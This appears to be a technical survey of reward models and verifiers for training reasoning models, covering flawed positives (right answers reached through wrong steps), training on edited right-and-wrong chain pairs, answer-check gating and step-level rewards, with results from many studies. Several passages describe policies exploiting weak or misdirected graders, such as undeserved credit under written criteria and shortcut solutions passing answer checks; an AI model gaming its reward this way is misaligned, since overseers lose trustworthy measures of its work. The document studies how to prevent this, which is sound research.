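A verifier that is good enough at the start of training may not be good enough at the end. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. They used the same problems for both, so the difference does not come from the stronger model failing only on harder problems.

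If the verifier accepted 95% of correct solutions from both models, its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12, and by Rad and colleagues' rule, training would take about five times as many steps to make the same progress. However, Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared finished models rather than following one policy through training. The errors of a policy that improves by fine-tuning might change differently.

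Their explanation is that weak models tended to make easily spotted errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The wrong-operand chain about pens follows the second pattern, since every step after the wrong price is consistent with it. As a policy improves, small errors like this may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors, even as errors of every kind become rarer.

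A more capable verifier did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, however, verifiers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues used verifiers to filter solutions from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

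Part of the reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution. This suggests that a verifier must be able to solve all or most of a problem before extra capability helps. Most of the models in this study date from 2024, and the best current ones can solve far harder problems, so the point at which accuracy levels off has probably moved. But policies have improved too, and the gap in capability between verifier and policy matters more than how capable either one is.

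Retraining the reward model during fine-tuning is one way to keep up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton work out what their law would predict if a developer collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model k times along the way:

R(d) = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

This expression peaks k times further out, where the true reward is k times as high. That is surely too optimistic for large k, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The added term also contains only β, so retraining does not reduce the losses that α reflects.

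### The cost of scoring every chain

Fine-tuning generates many chains, and the reward model has to score all of them. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, writing a chain and then training on it takes about 64 billion operations per token. A reward model with 72 billion parameters needs about 144 billion per token to read the chain, more than twice as much. If it also writes a check as long as the chain, scoring takes about four and a half times as much computation as writing the chain and training on it. Writing is also slower than reading, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

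Developers can save a lot of training time by using a strong verifier only on some answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that calls a small language model only when a rule-based check rejects an answer, and it made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues tested a similar system that added 26% to training time.

This kind of saving doesn't help with flawed positives. Their answers are right, so the rule accepts them and the verifier never runs. To find them, a developer would have to check the chains that the rule accepts, and the number of those grows as the policy improves.

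Using a strong verifier occasionally may be a better compromise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did so in one training step out of ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier in every second training step. Missed slips are more likely to cause a plateau than a collapse, so a strong verifier might need to score only a tenth of the chains. Nobody seems to have tried this with a verifier that checks the reasoning steps.

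### Standards that let the error through

Premise 4 holds best when a reward model has accurate labels but too little capacity or time to check the reasoning. In that case, a larger model should widen the score gap, and one that writes out its check should widen it more. The premise fails when the labels or grading instructions treat the flawed chain as sound, because a stronger reward model will then follow the wrong standard more closely.

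Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which language models graded medical answers against written criteria. With a weak judge, the undeserved share of the credit that the policy gained rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, so its extra capability prevented this problem. Yet when other judges compared the answers without using the criteria, they preferred those from the untrained model on 78% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

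The same could happen with the pens problem. If the instructions give full marks for a sound method and a correct total, even a verifier that notices 12 × 3 = 34 would have to give full marks to the chain whose errors cancel out. To prevent this, a developer has to tell the verifier that every line counts toward the score, or train it on examples in which a single wrong line lowers the score.

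## Training on near-identical right and wrong chains

A reward model may score 12 × 3 = 34 almost as highly as 12 × 3 = 36 because its training data rarely contrasted two such lines. The direct fix is to take a correct chain, change one number or symbol, and train the model on the pair. The labels should also be more accurate, since whoever made the edit knows which chain contains the error.

### Pairs for the pens problem

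These pairs would teach the main contrasts in the problem about 12 pens and 4 notebooks:

| Contrast | Question | Better line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | Total cost, notebooks at 5 dollars and pens at 3 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Operand, reversed | Total cost, notebooks at 3 dollars and pens at 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Operator | Total cost | 36 + 20 = 56 | 36 − 20 = 16 |
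| Operator, reversed | How much more do the pens cost than the notebooks? | 36 − 20 = 16 | 36 + 20 = 56 |
| Arithmetic | Total cost | 12 × 3 = 36 | 12 × 3 = 34 |
| None (a tie) | Total cost | 4 × 5 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

From the first row alone, a reward model might learn that 5 is a better number than 3, or that larger results are better, without using the question. The reversed row prevents this. If the score depends only on the line itself, a gap of Δ on the first pair means a gap of −Δ on the second. This has the same effect as labels that are wrong half the time, so a reward model that ignores the prices can do no better than giving both lines the same score. The last row trains the reward model to ignore harmless edits.

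The developer also has to decide what follows the edited line. If the chain has 4 × 3 = 12 and then 36 + 20 = 56, it contradicts itself, and a reward model can catch that without using the question. If the developer recomputes the total as 36 + 12 = 48, the error shows only when the chain is compared with the question. But then the answer is wrong too, and a reward model could learn to check only the answer. The training set therefore also needs pairs like the correct chain and the one with cancelling slips, which both end in 56.

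### RISE

Xu and colleagues built pairs of this kind in 2024 with a method called RISE. They had a policy write five solutions to each of about 9,000 mathematics problems, then formed an ordinary pair from one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer.

Next, the same model added errors to the correct solution one step at a time. Its prompt contained the problem, the solution so far, the step to edit, and an instruction to make one of the five types of error described earlier, such as changing a calculation symbol. The model replaced, swapped or deleted about ten tokens per step. Xu and colleagues discarded edits that changed too much of the text. They kept one edited step per problem for Qwen2 models and three for Llama 3.1 models.

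The filter measures only the size of an edit, so a harmless change from 4 × 5 to 5 × 4 could be counted as an error. Xu and colleagues considered this unlikely because almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a calculation.

They trained the policy on both kinds of pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against the starting policy. DPO uses the same pairwise loss as reward-model training, but computes the score from the policy's own probabilities.

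This works because of the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving it for the reward gives β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a problem. The constant cancels in a score gap:

Δ = β · log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − β · log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) )

The policy therefore acts as its own reward model. With β at 0.4, the value Xu and colleagues used for their smaller models, raising the odds of the correct step from 7:1 to 70:1 gives a score gap of 0.4 × ln 10, or 0.92. Any tokens that the two steps share before the edit also cancel, so the loss concentrates on the changed number and what follows it.

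Training on near-identical pairs can also make the correct step less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two steps and still falls if the wrong step's probability drops more. Xu and colleagues added a small term that pushes the correct step's probability up whenever it drops below its starting value. Removing this term lowered scores by at most half a percentage point.

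The table shows accuracy before training, after DPO on the ordinary pairs, and after training on both kinds.

| Policy | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary and edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 85.4% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 52.2% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 48.3% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
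| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 74.4% | 75.0% | 75.1% |

Most of the headline gain for Qwen2-7B on MATH came from the ordinary pairs. The edited pairs added 1.7 points, or about 85 of the 5,000 test problems. They added almost nothing for the newer Qwen2.5-7B. The whole method improved Qwen2-72B by about one point on each test.

Even training Qwen2-7B only to copy the chosen correct solutions, with no wrong ones for contrast, came close to RISE on MATH, scoring 59.1%. However, this imitation lowered the model's score on a programming test from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. Including wrong solutions may therefore do more to protect other skills than to improve mathematics.

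Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors that the trained policies made on MATH. Wrong substitutions and omitted terms became less common after training with the edited pairs, but not after training on ordinary pairs alone. This is the best evidence that the method works as intended, because the policy made these errors on its own. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common with either kind of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

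The choice of error types seems to matter little. When the editing prompt didn't specify an error type, Qwen2-7B still reached 59.7% on MATH. Using more edited steps per problem lowered its accuracy.

### A reward model trained on seven kinds of damage

The same idea can train a separate reward model. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) started from 3,000 GSM8K problems and 3,000 programming problems, each with a reference chain. A language model damaged each chain in several ways, and a second language model scored the results against written criteria. The reward model learned to predict these scores and to rank each reference chain above its damaged copies.

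For the mathematics problems, the table shows each type's share of the 18,764 damaged chains and its average score from the judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how often the trained reward model ranked the reference chain higher and the average score gap, both on problems that Han and colleagues held out of training.

| Damage | Share | Judge's score | Ranked correctly | Score gap |
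|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 14.0% | 0.36 | 97.8% | 0.52 |
| Wrong operation | 15.9% | 0.23 | 99.7% | 0.73 |
| Dropped case | 10.9% | 0.32 | 98.5% | 0.61 |
| Unit mismatch | 13.9% | 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.73 |
| Unsupported jump | 15.2% | 0.32 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| Premature answer | 14.8% | 0.37 | 99.6% | 0.65 |
| Wordy filler | 15.2% | 0.29 | 99.3% | 0.70 |

Premise 1 is clearly false for this reward model on errors of this kind. The gap is smallest for arithmetic slips, but it is still about half the scale. The wrong-operation class includes wrong formulas and equations as well as wrong operators, and no class is specifically for wrong operands. The judge also scored harshly, rating chains with an arithmetic slip only slightly above chains padded with empty text.

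Han and colleagues then used the reward model to train policies with GRPO. The policy writes a chain, and a second model, which stays fixed, reads the chain and writes the final answer or program. The reward for the chain is

R = 0.5 · V + 0.5 · s · u

Here V is 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise, and s is the reward model's score. The last factor, u, is the fixed model's success rate with the chain minus its success rate without one, with each rate estimated from three attempts.

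Suppose the fixed model solves the pens problem unaided a third of the time, and always answers 56 after reading either the correct chain or the one with cancelling slips, so u is 2/3 for both. If the reward model scores them 0.93 and 0.41, the rewards are 0.81 and 0.64. If the fixed model always solves the problem unaided, u is zero and both chains get 0.5, however well the reward model separates them. The score of 0.41 is also optimistically low. The reward model had no training on errors that cancel out, because Han and colleagues' instructions for damaging the mathematics chains required the final answer to change.

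The combined reward beat an answer check alone (or, for programs, running tests) in all three model families:

| Policy | Maths, check alone | Maths, combined | Code, check alone | Code, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 23.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.5% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 68.3% |

These runs trained only a small set of added parameters. When Han and colleagues trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters instead, the largest gain, in mathematics, shrank from 4.5 points to 1.8.

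Two further runs on code each changed one part of the method. Without the factor u, accuracy fell to 51.6%, below the result from running tests alone. Evidently, a chain can score well without helping the model that uses it. Accuracy was also 51.6% when Han and colleagues kept u but replaced the trained reward model with a general 7-billion-parameter model that followed the same written criteria. That model gave full marks to 573 of 600 chains, so it fits Premise 1 almost exactly. Training on damaged chains removed most of these tied scores. But Han and colleagues measured only final answers and programs, so it is unknown whether the policies made fewer small reasoning errors.

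### Injected errors and natural errors

A reward model that almost always ranks sound chains above edited ones may have learned to recognise editing rather than errors. In Han and colleagues' mathematics data, the sound chains are reference solutions and the flawed ones are a language model's rewrites, so a reward model could distinguish them by small differences in wording. Han and colleagues don't claim that their reward model works beyond the kinds of error they injected.

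Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared injected and natural errors. They trained small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. A fifth of the training chains contained injected errors, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. They then gave the models chains that stopped just after an injected or natural error and measured how often the models recognised it. The natural errors came from copies of the same models trained only on correct chains.

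| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Editing style can't easily explain the drop in multiplication. Wu and colleagues made the errors with a program that changes digits, which they designed after studying real mistakes. When they took 100 natural errors from each model and used the program to corrupt the same step 10,000 times, it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly.

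The remaining difference is where the errors occur. A natural error appears where the model's calculation goes wrong, so the model may get the same wrong result when it checks. An injected error usually conflicts with what the model would have written. Qwen's results fit this explanation: it corrected 99% of injected errors in multiplication but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures on natural errors it repeated the mistake.

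These models were policies correcting errors like their own, not reward models grading another model's work. A reward model built from a different or stronger model might not miss the same errors as the policy. The result is still a reason to avoid building both from the same small model and relying on injected errors to teach the reward model to catch what the policy misses.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) tried to remove the stylistic clues. They generated correct chains in formal logic, corrupted one step, and used a logic program to recompute everything after it. For most error types, the program also confirmed that the corrupted step did not follow from the earlier ones. They then translated both chains into English with the same names and background, so the two differed mainly in their reasoning.

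A process reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on these pairs was better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, raising the average score from 0.528 to 0.591. On ProcessBench, which tests natural errors in mathematics, its score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Zhang and colleagues' model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it started from a specialised mathematical model, while Chi and Wang's had to transfer from logic to mathematics as well as from injected to natural errors. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from training on injected errors.

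Developers can also make pairs by correcting an error that the policy actually made, so that the edited chain is the right one. If a training set had equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the reward model couldn't use signs of editing to tell which chain is wrong, and half of the errors would occur where real ones do. Finding the policy's errors requires a reliable checker, so injecting errors takes less work.

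### Searching for responses that the reward model misjudges

An error that the reward model already catches adds little to its training. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for the model's own failures.

To find bad responses with high scores, they train a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, they look at the policy's most likely next tokens and favour the one that the reward model scores highest, with a second term to keep the text readable. To find good responses with low scores, they use a policy that tends to write good responses and favour the token with the lowest score instead. They keep a bad response only if it scores above the original response it should lose to, and a good one only if it scores below the original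 response it should beat. They add these responses to the training set, which grows by about 10%, and train a new reward model on the full set from scratch.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Averaged across padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, the new reward models were less affected by the changes, though they did slightly worse on capitals. Ordinary accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset, a loss of three test pairs out of 512, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a loss of nine. Retraining from scratch was essential, since accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, close to guessing, when they instead continued training the old reward model on the new pairs alone.

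None of these tests involved arithmetic, but the search would suit minor errors. If a reward model doesn't check which price belongs to the notebooks, a search for high-scoring wrong chains should eventually find 4 × 3 = 12. Labelling the chains is harder, because REFORM labels each response according to the policy that wrote it, and a policy that tends to write wrong chains will sometimes write a correct one.

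*SPC* (2025) applies a similar contest to reasoning steps. One model learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones, and another learns to criticise them. To confirm that an altered step is wrong, the method has a language model complete the solution many times from both the original and the altered step, then compares the success rates. Like labels from sampled continuations, this check can miss errors that the model usually corrects, so it could discard some of the most useful examples.

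### Training on the reasons for a verdict

A reward model can prefer the right chain for a bad reason, such as its layout. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. They used GPT-5 to split human experts' explanations of such comparisons into separate points. During training, another language model matched each of the reward model's reasons to at most one of these points.

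The training reward is the match score if the verdict is right and zero otherwise. The match score is higher when the reasons that match the human's come first in the reward model's list. If the human gave two reasons and the reward model lists three, the match score is 1 when the first two match and 0.58 when the last two do.

Training a reward model on verdicts alone can improve its choices between responses while making its checks of them worse. Before training, a reward model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered 25% of the human reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered this to 21%, and training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. Training on verdicts alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%.

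Training on reasons also improved the verdicts. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in content, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning questions. The benefit was less consistent on RM-Bench's mathematics section, where a 14-billion-parameter version improved from 92.6% to 95.7% but the 30-billion-parameter version fell from 95.9% to 95.5%. A policy trained with the new model as its reward did better on general prompts and creative writing than one trained with the verdict-only model, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it made fewer reasoning errors.

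The verdict has to remain part of the reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The method also depends on human explanations, because even the best models they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

Edited chains could avoid that cost, since the edit shows why the altered chain is wrong. In the wrong-operand pair, the reason is that notebooks cost 5 dollars, not 3. A reward model that chose the correct chain only because the other looked edited would then receive no reward.

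## Adding answer checks and step-level rewards

Better training pairs can improve a reward model, but a developer doesn't have to rely on its score alone. If the correct answer is available, an answer check rules out the wrong-operand and wrong-operator chains, however highly the reward model scores them. The chain with cancelling slips still reaches the correct answer, so catching it takes a judge that checks the steps.

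### Combining the check with a score

An answer check helps less if a high reward-model score can make up for a wrong answer. Suppose a chain gets 0.1 for a right answer plus 0.9 times the reward model's score. A chain that uses a wrong operand, reaches a wrong answer and scores 0.95 gets a total of 0.86, while a correct chain that scores 0.80 gets 0.82. A hard gate prevents this by setting the reward to zero whenever the answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues' combined reward had a similar effect.

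*H²R* (2026), which combines an answer check with a reasoning score, compared training with and without such a gate. Accuracy was 45.7% with the gate and 39.1% when the two rewards were added together. Without the gate, 34% of wrong responses received high reasoning scores. These accuracies match 21 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the test may have been small enough for chance to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues describe a method called PAPO that goes further, using the step-level reward only to compare responses that have right answers.

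Gating has a drawback on hard problems. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the policy learns nothing from that group, even if one chain made a single mistake and the others were worthless.

The check also needs a reliable answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe rewards that replace the key with the policy's own most common answer. If the policy usually uses the pen price for the notebooks, such a reward would accept 48 and reject 56. Even with a good key, rule-based checkers handle unfamiliar formats differently. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested some on known answers rewritten in equivalent ways. One wrongly rejected 4.8% of them, while another returned no verdict on 12.7% but classified the rest correctly.

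### How often right answers hide wrong steps

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to competition problems from Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and had a language model judge each step. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers (194) contained at least one wrong step. An answer check would reward all the steps in solutions with right answers, though 18.2% of them were wrong, and penalise all the steps in solutions with wrong answers, though 49.9% of them were right.

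The second percentage is probably too high as a measure of useful work. The judge was instructed to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so in the wrong-operand chain, 36 + 12 = 48 would count as a right step. The judge also found no error in 18 solutions with wrong answers. Unless those solutions were incomplete or the answer key was wrong, it missed an error in each.

Stronger models still make such errors, though fewer of them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a real error. Physicists and language models labelled the solutions separately, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The two sides had disagreed on 16 of the 24, so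 the exact rate is uncertain.

Some published rates are much higher because of how researchers chose the problems. Mang and colleagues tested leading models from 2025 on 32 problems where every right answer from a small model had been a flawed positive. Of the right answers, 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were also flawed positives. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study of olympiad problems in which only 12.5% of right answers from o1, an older model, had fully correct reasoning.

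The reverse rate is the share of flawed chains that reach the right answer and so would pass an answer check. It was 22% (24 of 107) in Yeadon and colleagues' data. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, reports 49.5% for chains with a step that the text does not support. In some of these chains, the model relied on outside knowledge that happened to be right.

Many of these faults are larger than a slip. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts such as guessing a formula or searching numerically when the problem calls for a derivation. Across leading models, 8% to 44% of right answers depended on such a shortcut. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, then tested nearby numbers until a sequence matched. Every calculation in such a solution can be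 correct, so a judge that looks only for false steps may accept it.

### Judges that know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether showing a judge the correct answer helps it catch flawed solutions, using eight language models as judges. The share of flawed solutions caught rose by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but fell by 8 points when the answer was right, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The test therefore gave no sign that seeing the correct answer helps judges catch flawed positives.

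They then took solutions with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. The judges evidently relied heavily on whether the solution agreed with the answer they were given. A benchmark that supplies answers can therefore make a judge look good at checking reasoning when it is mostly comparing final answers.

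*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a related effect inside the judge. A simple classifier using one judge model's internal activations told valid from invalid reasoning with about 89% accuracy. On flawed positives that the judge had accepted, the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%. But these cases were chosen because the judge had got them wrong, so a classifier that tracks the judge's opinion would be expected to fail on them.

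### FAPO

*FAPO* keeps the answer check and adds a small judge model that looks for errors in solutions with right answers. For training data, Ding and colleagues collected right-answer solutions from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and had Qwen3-32B find the first error in each. They kept a solution only if Qwen3-32B gave the same result in three attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, on these labels.

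The judge's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly calls a solution flawed, the reward is reduced by the distance between the step it picks and the step with the error, divided by the total number of steps. If the error is in step 3 of 10 and the judge picks step 5, it gets 0.8. This penalty discourages guessing that a solution is flawed without finding the mistake.

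The main improvement from training was fewer false alarms. On a test set taken from ProcessBench, the share of the small model's flagged solutions that were actually flawed rose from 69% to 88%, while the share of flawed positives it caught fell from 98% to 91%. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM also caught 91%, but only 74% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. A larger judge can therefore also be too strict, often over trivia like the unsimplified fractions mentioned earlier.

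Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives are useful early in training, when the policy can rarely produce a fully correct solution, and harmful later. In a trial run, they gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The policy improved more slowly at first but ended up better than one trained with an answer check alone. They therefore chose a reward whose effect changes as the policy improves:

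- 1 for a right answer with no detected error;
- 0 for a right answer with a detected error;
- −1 for a wrong answer.

In a GRPO group, the average reward is then the share of fully correct chains minus the share with wrong answers. A flawed positive therefore has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber fully correct chains, and a negative one when fully correct chains outnumber wrong answers. Its advantage is +0.54 in a group with one correct chain, three flawed positives and four wrong answers, and −0.54 in a group with four correct chains, three flawed positives and one wrong answer. This is the half-marks rule from the theory of partial credit, on a different scale.

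The table compares Qwen2.5-32B after training with an answer check alone and with *FAPO*. The last two columns cover only solutions with right answers.

| Test | Accuracy | Flawed, according to Qwen3-32B | Flawed, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 of 20 |

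The third column may overstate the method's benefit. Qwen3-32B also labelled the judge's training data, so the policy could have learned to avoid the errors that this model detects and keep those it misses. People also found fewer flawed solutions, down from 15 to 9 out of 60, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The small improvement on multiple-choice questions makes sense, since a policy can more easily guess one of four letters than a number from 0 to 999.

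A harsher penalty seems to work better than the default. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy, performance was 32.1 when flawed positives got full reward, 34.6 when they got 1/3, 36.8 when they got 0 and 39.6 when they got −1/3. The paper's table gives 1/3 and −1/3 as the size of the penalty, but its formula implies they are the rewards. At −1/3, training starts to discourage flawed positives once fully correct chains are half as common as wrong answers, so the benefit of tolerating flawed chains may end quite early in training.

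### Rewards for individual steps

*FAPO* lowers the reward for the whole chain, including its correct steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues instead adjust the reward step by step. They had GPT-5 write several solutions to each training problem, then sorted the solutions by whether the answer was right. GPT-5 compared the two groups and wrote a marking scheme with up to eight items. Some items are steps that a solution should include, others are mistakes to avoid, and a few give credit for an especially good idea.

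During training, a smaller language model decides which items apply and assigns each to a step. The items assigned to step k of chain i add up to a step reward dₖᵢ. The advantage for every token in that step is

Aₖᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r) + ( dₖᵢ − mean(dₖ) ) / std(dₖ)

The first part is the usual GRPO advantage, based almost entirely on the answer. The second compares step k with step k in the group's other chains.

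Suppose the marking scheme for the pens problem gives equal credit for each of the three correct steps and has one penalty, for a wrong product. In the chain with cancelling slips, the judge assigns that penalty to the pens step. The four chains then get these advantages:

| Chain | Answer check alone | Pens step | Notebooks step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.58 | +2 | +1.58 |
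| Wrong operand | −1 | −0.42 | −2 | −0.42 |
| Wrong operator | −1 | −0.42 | 0 | −2.73 |
| Cancelling slips | +1 | −0.73 | 0 | +1.58 |

Training now discourages the step 12 × 3 = 34 even though the final answer is right. In the other flawed chains, the penalty is largest at the error. But the step 4 × 5 = 22 gets an advantage of zero, because the single penalty was already applied to the other error and the lost credit only cancels the reward for a right answer.

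The marking schemes can also miss slips that GPT-5 did not foresee. In a check of about 8,000 problems, they listed only 1.2 mistakes per problem on average. An unlisted slip lowers the reward only if it spoils a required step.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% before training to 72.5% with step-level rewards. Training with an answer check and the DAPO algorithm gave 67.3%, and using the same marking schemes to produce one score for the whole chain gave 69.0%. Keeping only the items that name mistakes gave 72.0%, so penalties for errors alone may provide most of the benefit. Training with a much smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, still gave 71.0%.

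There is much less evidence that the steps improved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the policy trained with step-level rewards gave 14 right answers, and a language model found no wrong steps in any of them. The policy trained with whole-chain scores gave 12 right answers, two of them with wrong steps, but a difference of two is too small to support a conclusion. Xie, Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as the only model that never reached a right answer through wrong steps, but their table shows the same for the untrained model, which gave only four right answers.

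Comparing each step with its counterparts was essential. Without this comparison, the policy put all its reasoning into one step that received all the available credit, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%. The judge also has to assign items to the right steps, and it agreed with human annotators 81% of the time.

### A reward against unexplained leaps

Mang and colleagues suspected that solutions jump to the right result because models have sometimes memorised the answer. When they made a model answer immediately, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of problems where its solutions had contained such jumps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed positive. They consider memorisation a likely cause but have not proved it.

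The reward model is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sample solutions, using marking schemes Gemini had also written. Among solutions with correct final answers, 98% of those the reward model scored 0 were flawed, a far higher share than among those it gave full marks.

According to the earlier counts, training on this score made such leaps much rarer. On AIME 2024, it also raised the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts, from 26.7% to 62.6%. The policy trained with an answer check got the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but on over half of those, every attempt with the right answer had flawed reasoning.

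The method's reliance on Gemini is a serious limitation. Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training scores and judged whether the final solutions were sound. Mang and colleagues also removed problems where its answer differed from the answer key, so the method needs an outside model that can already solve the problems. Human checks showed no sign that Gemini favoured their policy, but they never tested whether the marking schemes help beyond having Gemini score solutions directly. That would have required about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

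### Four reward settings on a small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares answer checks and step-level rewards on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. To compute the step-level reward, a rule, not a learned judge, compares the result of each step with the steps of a reference solution. The reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

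| Training reward | Right answers | Valid chains | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 64% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Answers only | 54% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Step-level rewards seriously reduced validity when used alone and worked best with a small reward for the answer. But validity is weak evidence here. A chain is valid if it is logically well formed, without contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. The paper doesn't identify who or what judged this, though GPT-4o sorted errors by type in a separate analysis. The definition also doesn't require the right numbers, so the wrong-operand chain might count as valid.

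The validity scores also come from only 45 questions and a single training run per reward. The mixed reward's lead over the untrained model is only two questions. The fall to 0.22 is much larger, about 15 questions, but it is hard to interpret because the last column shows that training on the share of matching steps apparently lowered that share from 0.79 to 0.64. According to the paper's abstract, the policy trained on matching steps wrote chains that were more valid and closer to the reference length than those of the policy trained on answers, but the paper's table shows the opposite on both counts. The matching-step policy's tendency to write long chains with repeated steps may explain some of this, but the results need repeating.

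The two rewards also need to be weighted carefully. With 10% of the reward for steps and 90% for answers, accuracy was 49%, lower than with either reward alone, though this was again a single run.

### The price of stricter marking

A step-level reward can penalize sound work that differs from the reference. A solution to the pens problem could price four pairs of a pen and a notebook at 4 × 8 = 32, then add the other eight pens at 8 × 3 = 24, for a total of 56. If the reference steps give 36, 20 and 56, only the last step matches, so this correct chain scores 1/3, while the wrong-operator chain scores 2/3 because it gets two steps right before it subtracts.

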